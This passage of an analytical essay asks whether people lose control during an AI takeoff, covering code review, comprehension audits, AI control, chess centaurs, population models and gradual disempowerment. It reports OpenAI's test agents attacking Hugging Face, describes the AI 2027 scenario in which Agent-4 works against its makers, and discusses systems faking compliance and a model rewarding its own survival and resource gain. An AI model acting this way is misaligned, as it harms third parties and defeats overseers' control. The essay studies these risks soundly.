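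Studies of open-source software are similarly mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Reviewers may be checking less of the AI-generated code but checking it more closely.

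Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source projects in AI research, which is closer to the case at issue here. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The rate of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. About 80% of the changes without detectable AI use still received a formal review, the same share as before, so counting reviews alone would have missed the decline in comments.

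The evidence from inside the laboratories is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that an expert couldn't understand. If they are right, adding reviewers or slowing the work down would still help when people first lose track of AI research.

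People can check whether they still understand a laboratory's research by testing a sample of it. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the laboratory may not release any system that depends on that work until they can. If a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. No laboratory has tried this yet, and a company under pressure could make the questions easier. But the number of audits needed depends on the failure rate, not on how much the laboratory produces, so it could produce ten times as much without needing ten times as many auditors.

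An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly people notice something they weren't expecting. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Laboratories also paused some of their work that summer and autumn, but these responses came too late to prevent the attack. A single incident is weak evidence of how long the next one would take to discover.

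### Letting machines watch machines

If people are too slow to supervise fast systems, they could have other fast systems do it. The software company in He and colleagues' study took this approach to code review. In AI research, a trusted system would read the other systems' output, stop anything that looked dangerous and pass the hard cases to people. This could let people keep control of a process too fast for them to follow.

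People who rely on one AI system to supervise another need some reason to trust the supervisor. If they can't check its work, they need a further system to check it, and that one needs checking too. The same problem arises over time when each generation of supervisors vets the next. For example, if each handover had a 95% chance of preserving what people wanted, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would succeed is about 60%. Real failures may not be independent, which could be worse, since two systems with similar training may overlook the same thing.

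The chain of supervision can end if people can check at least one link themselves. They can use a weaker system that they understand fairly well to watch a stronger one that they don't. They can also check arguments they could not have found, or inspect a random sample of what the supervisor approved. Researchers on AI control design procedures that should work even if the stronger system deliberately tries to defeat them. A physical limit on computing power doesn't depend on any machine being honest, except perhaps to measure capability. Each of these methods is easier while the gap between people and machines is moderate, which is another reason speed matters.

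Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an aid to human understanding but not as a replacement for it, because nobody has proved that it is adequate. They know of no frontier laboratory that has put the more ambitious methods for supervising superhuman systems into production. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed programmers and found no support for the claim that AI review removes the burden of reviewing AI-written code, although overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review.

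In a June 2026 interview with Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. That is a poor basis for relying on the plans, but it is also far from showing that people must lose control, as a defender of the passive-observer claim would need to do.

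### Which decisions can wait

Trustworthy superintelligent advisers would change which decisions people have to make before takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers the view that people should work on giving superintelligence the right goals and leave every other problem until later. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems better than people can now.

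MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later too. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came afterwards.
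- An opportunity may close. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could last into the takeoff.
- Some things take years however good the advice is, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing the people in office.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

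MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who remain in control to go on making hugely important decisions during and after takeoff, although this list, taken alone, seems to suggest that all their important choices come before it. Some of the early measures are meant to improve those later decisions. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove obstacles to officials' use of advanced AI, so that officials get good advice in time. They also suggest deliberately postponing some decisions. An international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system would give people time to work out, with superintelligent help, how to govern space.

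All of this depends on people still being in control by then. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so people have to prevent one rather than react to it. That is a strong reason to act early even if takeoff is slow. But it applies only to mistakes that people can't undo, and many decisions in a takeoff, such as how much computing power to release next month, can be reversed.

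### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts a human decision in the middle of a very fast takeoff. By autumn 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4, which think roughly fifty times as fast as people and get through a year of work every week. An older system, Agent-3, helps monitor them and reports evidence that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, someone leaks it to the press, and a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

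The scenario then splits in two, depending on whether a committee of company leaders and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4. If it does, AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. If the committee instead slows down, investigates, shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer successors from an earlier model, people stay in control.

The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its authors found plausible. But it does show that a forecast can include both extremely rapid self-improvement and a decisive human choice partway through. That choice depends on earlier preparations, because the company already had a weaker system it could trust to report problems, a committee with the authority to act, and control of the hardware. The committee members don't need to understand how Agent-4 thinks, as long as they take the warning seriously while Agent-4 can still be switched off.

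The committee has very little time. In July 2026, nine days passed before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Agent-4 would do more than a year of work in that time. The committee is also very small, and almost everyone else in the story, including nearly all of OpenBrain's own researchers, has to wait for its vote.

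## Whether people stay as they are while machines improve

Agent-4's advantage over the committee in *AI 2027* depends on the assumptions that the committee members think no faster than people do today and that they are separate from the machine. Hutter's outsiders are helpless for the same two reasons. Other writers expect people to improve along with the machines, to form one larger intelligence with them, or to remain their research partners. If any of these writers is right, even a fast takeoff need not turn people into observers.

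### Enhancing the human mind

Vinge preferred to reach superhuman intelligence through "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people more capable. In 1993 he thought this was already happening, since a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. It seemed easier to him than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Engineers could add to human abilities without first working out what a mind is, as they would have to when building AI from nothing.

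Kurzweil expected a more physical merger, in which microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect neurons to computers and people would do part of their thinking in hardware. Because the hardware would keep improving and the brain would not, he accepted that the machine part would eventually do most of the thinking. If the two parts start out equal and the machine part doubles every year, the biological part supplies about 0.1% of the total after ten years.

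The biological part then becomes the slow part. Suppose a merged person wants her brain to approve whatever her machine part proposes. If the machine part thinks a million times faster, like Vinge's prisoner, each second her brain hesitates is eleven and a half days of waiting in the machine part's own time. She would lose any race against a system that doesn't have to wait for a brain. If she lets the machine part act without approval, her brain, though it shares a head with the machine part, is in much the same position as Hutter's outsiders.

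Kurzweil could reply that the person is the whole system, so she hasn't lost control just because most of her thinking happens in hardware. This is a defensible view of personal identity, but it preserves human agency by counting the merged being as human. Someone who considers that being a successor to humans would say that humans had been replaced. The reply also doesn't cover people who can't afford to merge or don't want to. Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite, in which case everyone else would watch other people take over.

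Timing is also a problem. Brain implants in 2026 can help some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but every new device needs surgery and years of trials, which new software does not. Superintelligent systems might invent much better implants after a takeoff, but people would then depend on those systems to offer them.

Ordinary learning is a more modest kind of enhancement, and chess provides evidence that machines can help with it. Using the gradual spread of chess computers, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that players improved by training with them, because the computers stood in for scarce human training partners. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit such mistakes.

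People can also learn things from machines that no person knew before. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and her colleagues extracted concepts from the program's internal workings, kept those that were new and teachable, and presented them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters played better afterwards, without implants. So human ability isn't fixed, though four players are a tiny sample. The grandmasters also remained far weaker than the best programs, and a takeoff would give people much less time to catch up.

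### Intelligence as a network

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expected people to be part of any superhuman intelligence. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's article, he argued that intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with the world through senses and action. A program that redesigns itself inside a computer lacks this interaction, so he did not think it could become superhuman on its own. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the global brain.

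Heylighen's argument supports the need for interaction with the world better than it supports the need for people. Cameras, robots and automated laboratories also connect computers to the world, and already did when he wrote. He could answer that current AI systems got most of their knowledge from text written by people with bodies and senses. That is true, and it explains why AI needed people in the past, but it doesn't show that AI will always need them, particularly once machines can run experiments and collect their own data.

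Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a research team at Google, reach a similar conclusion from history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. In their account, earlier "intelligence explosions" created larger social units and did not improve individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions that outlast their members. The researchers expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

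Their more recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Evans and his co-authors summarise a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B that two of them worked on. The models' written reasoning resembled a debate among several voices that questioned, checked and reconciled one another's claims. Developers had not trained the models to do this, but models start to produce more of this conversation when training rewards only correct answers. The researchers also prompted and amplified the conversation directly, and concluded that it causes the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

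If this is right, several perspectives reason better than one. But all the perspectives in the study came from a single model, with no person taking part. The result therefore slightly weakens the case for a lasting need for people, because a machine that can generate its own critics has less need of human ones. It doesn't support a need for many separate agents either.

The historical argument has a similar gap. People took part in the explosions that followed the invention of language and writing because nothing else could, so their involvement in every case so far is poor evidence that they are needed. Similarly, every army before 1900 had horses, but that was poor evidence that armies would always need them.

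Evans and colleagues also propose "institutional alignment", which means governing AI agents through digital versions of courts, markets and bureaucracies. Human societies use these institutions, whose roles and rules hold whoever fills the roles, rather than relying on everyone being virtuous. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination, for example, while a court's AI checks whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, but Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and consider it unworkable for billions of agents.

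Such checks could help people keep control of systems they can't supervise one by one. But the proposal depends on roles mattering more than who fills them, as in the paper's example of a courtroom with a judge, an attorney and a jury. If an AI system fills the judge's role better than a person does, this reasoning gives no grounds for keeping the person. The paper does have people remain in the loop in the institutions it proposes, but it doesn't argue that those institutions would work worse without them. A society can still reserve a role for people on other grounds, as many countries reserve jury service for their citizens without claiming that foreigners are worse at weighing evidence.

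### Doing AI research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta's AI research laboratory, propose building AI systems to keep people in AI research. They don't claim that people will stay by default. In their programme, which they call "co-improvement", people and AI do AI research together so that both become more capable. They contrast this with self-improving AI, which they describe as aiming to remove people from the process as soon as possible.

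Developers made AI much better at coding by working on coding specifically, and Weston and Foerster want them to do the same for research collaboration. The first step would be to create benchmarks that measure how well an AI system works with researchers, and the next would be to build training data and methods that raise the scores. The skills to be measured and trained cover the whole research process, including choosing a problem, designing experiments with a person, running them and working out why a method failed. They also include helping groups compare their views and reach a decision. The goal is better research, whereas Weston and Foerster think some existing "AI scientist" systems are built to produce more papers.

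Weston and Foerster give two reasons to prefer joint research by people and AI to full automation. The first is speed, because people and AI are good at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself alone. Past breakthroughs took researchers years of small results and dead ends, so a good AI collaborator should help them find the next one sooner. The second is safety, because a person who takes part at every step has more chances to notice that the research is heading somewhere harmful and redirect it. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, since "solving AI" doesn't by itself include what people need. They also hope that joint research will produce better safety methods, perhaps even AI that people can prove safe.

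The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. Its safety argument depends on researchers understanding the work well enough to redirect it, which gets harder as output grows. People are supposed to become more capable too, but the benchmarks measure only the AI's skill as a collaborator, so a laboratory could score very well while its researchers learned nothing.

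Ciancarini and Pareschi define two quantities that such benchmarks would need to keep apart. Let P be performance on some task, H a person working alone, A an AI system working alone, and H + A the two together:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Suppose a person scores 60 alone, an AI scores 80 alone, and the two score 75 together. Augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, is 15. Synergy, the team's gain over the better partner, is −5, because the AI would do better alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite an analysis of many experiments that found augmentation on average, but not synergy.

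A competitor has a reason to drop the human as soon as synergy becomes negative. Weston and Foerster's argument about speed then counts against them, because a laboratory that keeps its researchers for safety has to accept slower progress. They come close to predicting this themselves, since they expect AI to surpass people by a large margin on every measure in the long run, and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system able to improve itself. Yet they also imagine a world in which people are "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision. The two expectations are compatible only if people are necessary for some reason other than performance, such as a rule requiring their consent.

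Co-improvement could still be worth pursuing even if synergy lasts only a few years, because researchers would have those years to influence later systems, and some of that influence might persist. The likely length of this period is an empirical question, and chess is the best-documented case.

### When people stopped helping at chess

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit teams of people and computers, to encourage work on amplification. Garry Kasparov introduced a contest of this kind in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Each player used chess programs to help choose moves. In later "freestyle" tournaments, teams could combine several people and several programs. Such a team became known as a centaur.

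*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that chess teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, at first outperformed both the best people and the best engines alone, in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The engines were already superhuman, but players said they had learned where their own judgement was better.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who analyses chess games, found more mixed results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines alone, all from the same years. The teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the engines on the average size of their errors. The engines' best results on error came mostly from one series of matches with longer thinking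 times, so that comparison may be a little unfair to the teams.

People's contribution was also changing. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which engine to trust when two disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgement. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Skill at working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. People could still gain an advantage by choosing and configuring the engines well, but being a grandmaster no longer helped much.

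Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, gives later evidence. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that its author won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when publicly available engines were too weak to affect the result. In the world championship final that began in June 2015, even the last-placed player lost only three of his 16 games and drew the rest, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. In the 32nd final, which ended in October 2022, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a participant in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

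These draws suggest that no finalist could add enough to an engine's play to beat another finalist with an engine. They don't quite show that people added nothing, because very strong play tends to produce draws anyway. The Spectator notes that a leading engine tournament starts its games from unbalanced positions to avoid too many draws. A better test would match human-engine teams against engines alone on equal hardware, as the freestyle events partly did.

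Human advisers therefore probably stopped being useful to chess engines between 2008 and the early 2020s. According to a February 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, engines had been too strong "for years now" for a human adviser to make sense. If Shoresh is right about the freestyle tournaments, people remained useful for at least eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, but that is no reason to expect the same timetable in AI research.

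Once an engine is much stronger than its human partner, the partner can do more harm than good. If a player overrules the engine on 20 moves and the engine was right on 19, he can improve the game at most once and damage it up to 19 times. Ciancarini and Pareschi call this kind of human intervention an "asymmetric error channel". They add that people can still be valuable at a higher level, by setting objectives, choosing tools and dealing with exceptions.

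But machines now do some of that higher-level work too. Combining chess engines still helps, because engines built on different principles have different strengths. Marginal Revolution describes a Google DeepMind system in which a program, rather than a person, chooses between up to ten versions of AlphaZero. The system plays better than AlphaZero alone. In Shoresh's own experiments, the "human" half of the team was a program that imitates human play. He found a high potential for synergy between it and a stronger engine, which suggests that human-like judgement may remain useful even when no human supplies it.

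Chess has a fixed goal and an undisputed result, so it tests only whether people help to choose the moves. In AI research somebody must also decide what to aim for, and a bad decision may not show up as a loss. People still make that kind of decision in chess, where they hold tournaments that exclude engines, and millions follow the games even though any good engine would play better. Those tournaments survive because organisers can enforce the ban and because nobody wants to watch a machine make the better moves, so players have nothing to gain from them.

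### A model in which people and AI evolve together

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao allow both people and AI to change, modelling them as two populations that affect each other's growth. AI systems "reproduce" when their owners deploy more copies, and the kinds that spread fastest become the most common. Lo and Zhao use the model to examine whether this process favours systems that help people.

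Each AI system can use all its resources to copy itself, or give up a fraction c of them to serve people. Lo and Zhao call the second option aligned. In each cycle of training and deployment, there is a probability p of a shared failure that hits every system of the same family. People then restore an aligned system with probability s and any other system with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they direct their help. A family may also have some capacity to restore itself, h_A, which can be compared with the human capacity, h_H.

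Helping people works like insurance. It slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its chances after a failure. When people offer no reward apart from restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that spreads best is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches systems that did nothing to earn it, and the third subtracts what the systems can do for themselves.

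For example, suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping people uses 10% of a system's resources. If people direct their help perfectly and AI can't restore itself, 20% of AI's behaviour will be aligned. If people direct their help correctly 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero. Once AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's, the share is zero however accurate people are.

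Even if some AI behaviour is aligned, the share may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned behaviour makes the human population grow faster, that other AI behaviour makes it shrink, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and can increase without limit, people need at least half of AI behaviour to be aligned. If the aligned share stays below the level people need, and AI can grow fast enough without people, the human population eventually falls to zero.

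Chance matters when the two populations influence each other. A larger human population can restore more AI systems, which makes helping people more worthwhile and so lets the human population grow further. The same feedback can also make a shrinking human population shrink further. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of failures from one starting point. In 52% of them, aligned behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, five early failures held back the AI population long enough for aligned behaviour to reach that level. In another run with only one early failure, the AI population grew too fast and people died out.

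People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the result, people who don't check have more descendants in the model than people who do, so careful checking disappears. Direct control also has limits. In one example, where people misjudge 10% of systems, a penalty on unhelpful systems favours real compliance only if it removes between about 12% and 56% of their growth. A lighter penalty isn't worth avoiding, and a heavier one favours systems that merely look compliant. When people stop imposing penalties, the alignment that the penalties produced can wear away within a generation.

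Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the numbers. They list several simplifications. In the model, copies of a system act independently of one another, and AI behaviour usually adjusts at once to whatever spreads best. They assume the effect of AI on human population growth rather than deriving it from an economic model. Their AI systems don't plan or try to influence the people who judge them. The model also leaves out institutions and collective decisions.

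The last omission matters most for the passive-observer claim. People in the model change only over generations of 25 to 30 years, as some inherited tendencies become more common than others. Real people can set up an inspectorate within a year and pay for it through taxes, a standard solution when everyone benefits from work that nobody wants to do alone. So when careful checking dies out in the model, it is partly because Lo and Zhao gave people no way to agree on it.

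### Being needed and being in control

A person can be indispensable to a system without having any control over what it does. So the fact that Heylighen's network, the centaurs and co-improvement all include people doesn't show that people won't be passive, though critics of the singularity sometimes argue as if it did.

Evans and his co-authors give an example that weakens the case for their own optimism. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, and they conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Although he was part of the system, keeping the accounts would have given him no way to make the city store more grain for bad years. Most people in a global network of trillions of AI agents could be in the same position.

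In Lo and Zhao's model, if AI can't restore itself at all, the human population can never fall to zero, because AI depends completely on people. People can still suffer repeated disasters, though. In one simulation of this case, AI spreads and people decline until too few are left to repair it. AI then collapses, and people recover until the cycle starts again.

Being needed gives people control only if they can make their help conditional. Railway workers can stop the trains because they can agree to strike and set terms for returning to work. The horses that once pulled a city's goods were just as necessary, but could do neither. In the model, if people restore helpful and unhelpful systems equally often, AI has no incentive to help them, even when it cannot survive without them.

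## Whether society reacts: the charge of technological determinism

Workers can set terms for their help only if they act together, through unions, courts, parliaments and other institutions. Lo and Zhao left these institutions out of their model, and critics say that many forecasts of advanced AI omit them too. Such forecasts describe the technology in detail and predict its effects on people as if people would do nothing about it. The critics call this technological determinism, a charge that fits some forecasts much better than others.

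### A model with no outside disruptions

In *Large Language Models* (2025), Ishizaki and Sugiyama ask whether language models could bring about a singularity. In the design they propose, people train a first model on example data, and the model then takes over its own training. It writes tasks for itself, answers them, grades the answers and learns from the grades. It gives high grades to whatever helps it survive, keep its goals, become more intelligent and acquire resources. The decisive step comes when the model can write all the code for training a successor from scratch, after which models can have "offspring" that can have offspring of their own.

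To predict how many models there would be, Ishizaki and Sugiyama borrow equations from population biology. With unlimited resources, the number of models N grows exponentially. With limited resources it levels off at L, the number that the resources can support. They then suppose that later models get better at acquiring and using resources:

dN/dt = N · (a·N² − (k/L)·N + r)

Here k is the growth rate when resources are plentiful, and a measures the gains from better models. If r equals k, the equation differs from the one for limited resources only by those gains. The population then grows without bound if a is greater than k/(4L²).

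For example, if k and r are 1 per year and L is 100 models, the threshold for a is 0.000025. If a is 0.00002, a population that starts small levels off at about 138 models. If a is 0.00005, the growth rate falls to half its starting value by the time there are 100 models, then rises without limit.

People supply the first model's data, but nothing in the equations represents anything they do afterwards. Ishizaki and Sugiyama explicitly assume "no external disruptions or other limiting factors", a condition they take from Chalmers. This assumption excludes bans and simple unwillingness to build the next system, the kinds of defeater that Chalmers thought most likely.

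If governments instead close down enough models to reduce the growth rate by 0.6, a small population levels off at about 55 models in the example where a is 0.00005. If they wait until there are more than about 145 models, the same policy slows the growth but can't stop it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the timing of a reaction can determine whether it prevents runaway growth or only delays it.

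Ishizaki and Sugiyama don't conclude that people are helpless. They end by calling for strict oversight, safety research and broad public debate, which would be pointless if nobody could disrupt the process.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jedlička (2026) gives the fullest version of the criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He deals with Ishizaki and Sugiyama briefly, calling the unhindered progress in their account highly unlikely in the real world. He mainly criticizes two other accounts, both of which discuss society at length. Neither needs an intelligence explosion, because people in them lose influence slowly, through changes that each look manageable.

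Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to seize it. In their view, economies, cultures and states mostly serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the second is that the systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and his co-authors think the second reason matters more than most people realise, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

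In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, so they have less to spend and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could also come to depend less on people. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves would not need human followers.

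Nobody has to intend any of this. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. An AI system is cheap to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so human ability declines before AI has fully replaced it. If voters try to protect jobs by law, companies can use some of their growing AI profits to change the law or persuade voters.

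In the milder of two results that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In the more severe one, people can't afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

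Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise engineer dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For instance, people who no longer know which reports to believe will find it harder to agree on what to do after an attack on the grid.

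### What Jedlička thinks is missing

Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that limits it. He writes that they reduce people to "relatively static onlookers", with society sliding towards catastrophe and hardly anyone opposing it. To correct this, he lists social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads and its consequences.

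He begins with how people interpret a technology. They act on what they believe about it, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Similarly, laid-off workers who blame AI may turn against it even if they lost their jobs because of bad management.

Beliefs have larger effects when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI companies, opposed by people who have lost work or independence to AI. He sees early signs of this conflict in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and American screenwriters' 2023 demands for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

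Early choices can also become very hard to reverse. The British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects some present decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run, to be similarly hard to reverse.

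Jedlička expects political systems to diverge as well. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. He therefore doubts the prediction by Kulveit and his co-authors that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

Jedlička's last group of mechanisms comes from psychology. People can become attached to AI systems that seem to respond to them. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded with robots at home within days and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers, although the robots couldn't speak. AI systems that restrict people could instead provoke reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Some people might therefore campaign for AI and others against it, even after living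 with similar systems.

Jedlička uses these mechanisms to develop the idea of a social singularity, the point at which people's expectation of a technological singularity becomes powerful enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI. It could happen before the technological singularity and even prevent it, which would make the prediction self-defeating. Or people could ignore the warnings, and the technological singularity could follow anyway. Ordinary protest or a delay in passing regulations doesn't count, because the reaction has to change AI's direction.

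Some evidence suggests that expectations already influence politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how warnings about AI reached governments in 2023 and 2024. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training, and the president of the European Commission repeated another group's warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety tests for large models, but the governor vetoed it. These events changed what politicians talked about more than what companies built, so they fall short of a social singularity. The 2026 campaigns for a slowdown are a more plausible example of one.

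### Whether resistance changes the outcome

Jedlička's description of the work he criticizes is not quite fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". They discuss strikes and boycotts, and expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain an alternative to human workers. Jedlička himself notes that they expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off a revolution. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. She also allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse.

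People in these accounts therefore do react, but they lose. The phrase "static onlookers" fits another account that Jedlička mentions, by Krook, in which AI systems come to run society unchallenged. Kulveit and his co-authors, by contrast, argue that humans become passive, and their argument depends on the premise that resistance weakens as AI replaces human work.

The history Jedlička cites doesn't refute this premise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The revolts are good evidence that people resist disruptive technology, which Kulveit and his co-authors can accept.

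The revolts also took place in a society that depended on its workers. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. On this view, nineteenth-century workers could fail to stop the machines and still win better conditions later, because employers and governments needed them. Crane drivers can close a port by striking, but they would lose that power if the cranes ran themselves.

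But people lose this leverage gradually, and those who see the loss coming can use what they still have. Jedlička's emphasis on expectation is most useful here. While governments still depend on wages and votes, for example, voters could demand a share of AI profits for everyone or a law that reserves certain decisions for people. Kulveit and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That is a reason for worry, but it doesn't show that people can't make such a plan.

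The outcome therefore depends on whether people organise faster than they lose influence, and neither side estimates how fast either happens. In the altered version of Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model, an early policy led to a different final population, while a late one only delayed unlimited growth. Laws to protect human influence could work similarly, and people who wait too long may also no longer be able to pass them.

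Jedlička's other mechanisms could work for or against human influence. Lock-in could preserve a law that requires human judges, but it could also preserve a hospital's dependence on a system that no staff member could replace. People who love their AI companions might vote against restricting them, and Kulveit and his co-authors count such companions among the ways people lose influence over culture. Differences between countries could leave people in charge in some places, if those countries can withstand competition, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe considers a main reason technology seems to drive history.

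A change in the path a technology takes can also change the outcome. Railway engineers could have built a good network with a different gauge, but once the politicians had chosen one, replacing it would have meant rebuilding tracks and trains. Similarly, a five-year delay in automating the civil service might have a lasting effect if a country used the time to write rules that later governments found hard to repeal.

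Jedlička's position is hard to test. He accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, so years of calm would not count against him. He also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and that people may be less lucky with a technology more intelligent than they are. His paper gives good reasons to expect conflict and a wider range of possible futures, but much weaker reasons to expect people to win.

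### What counts as determinism

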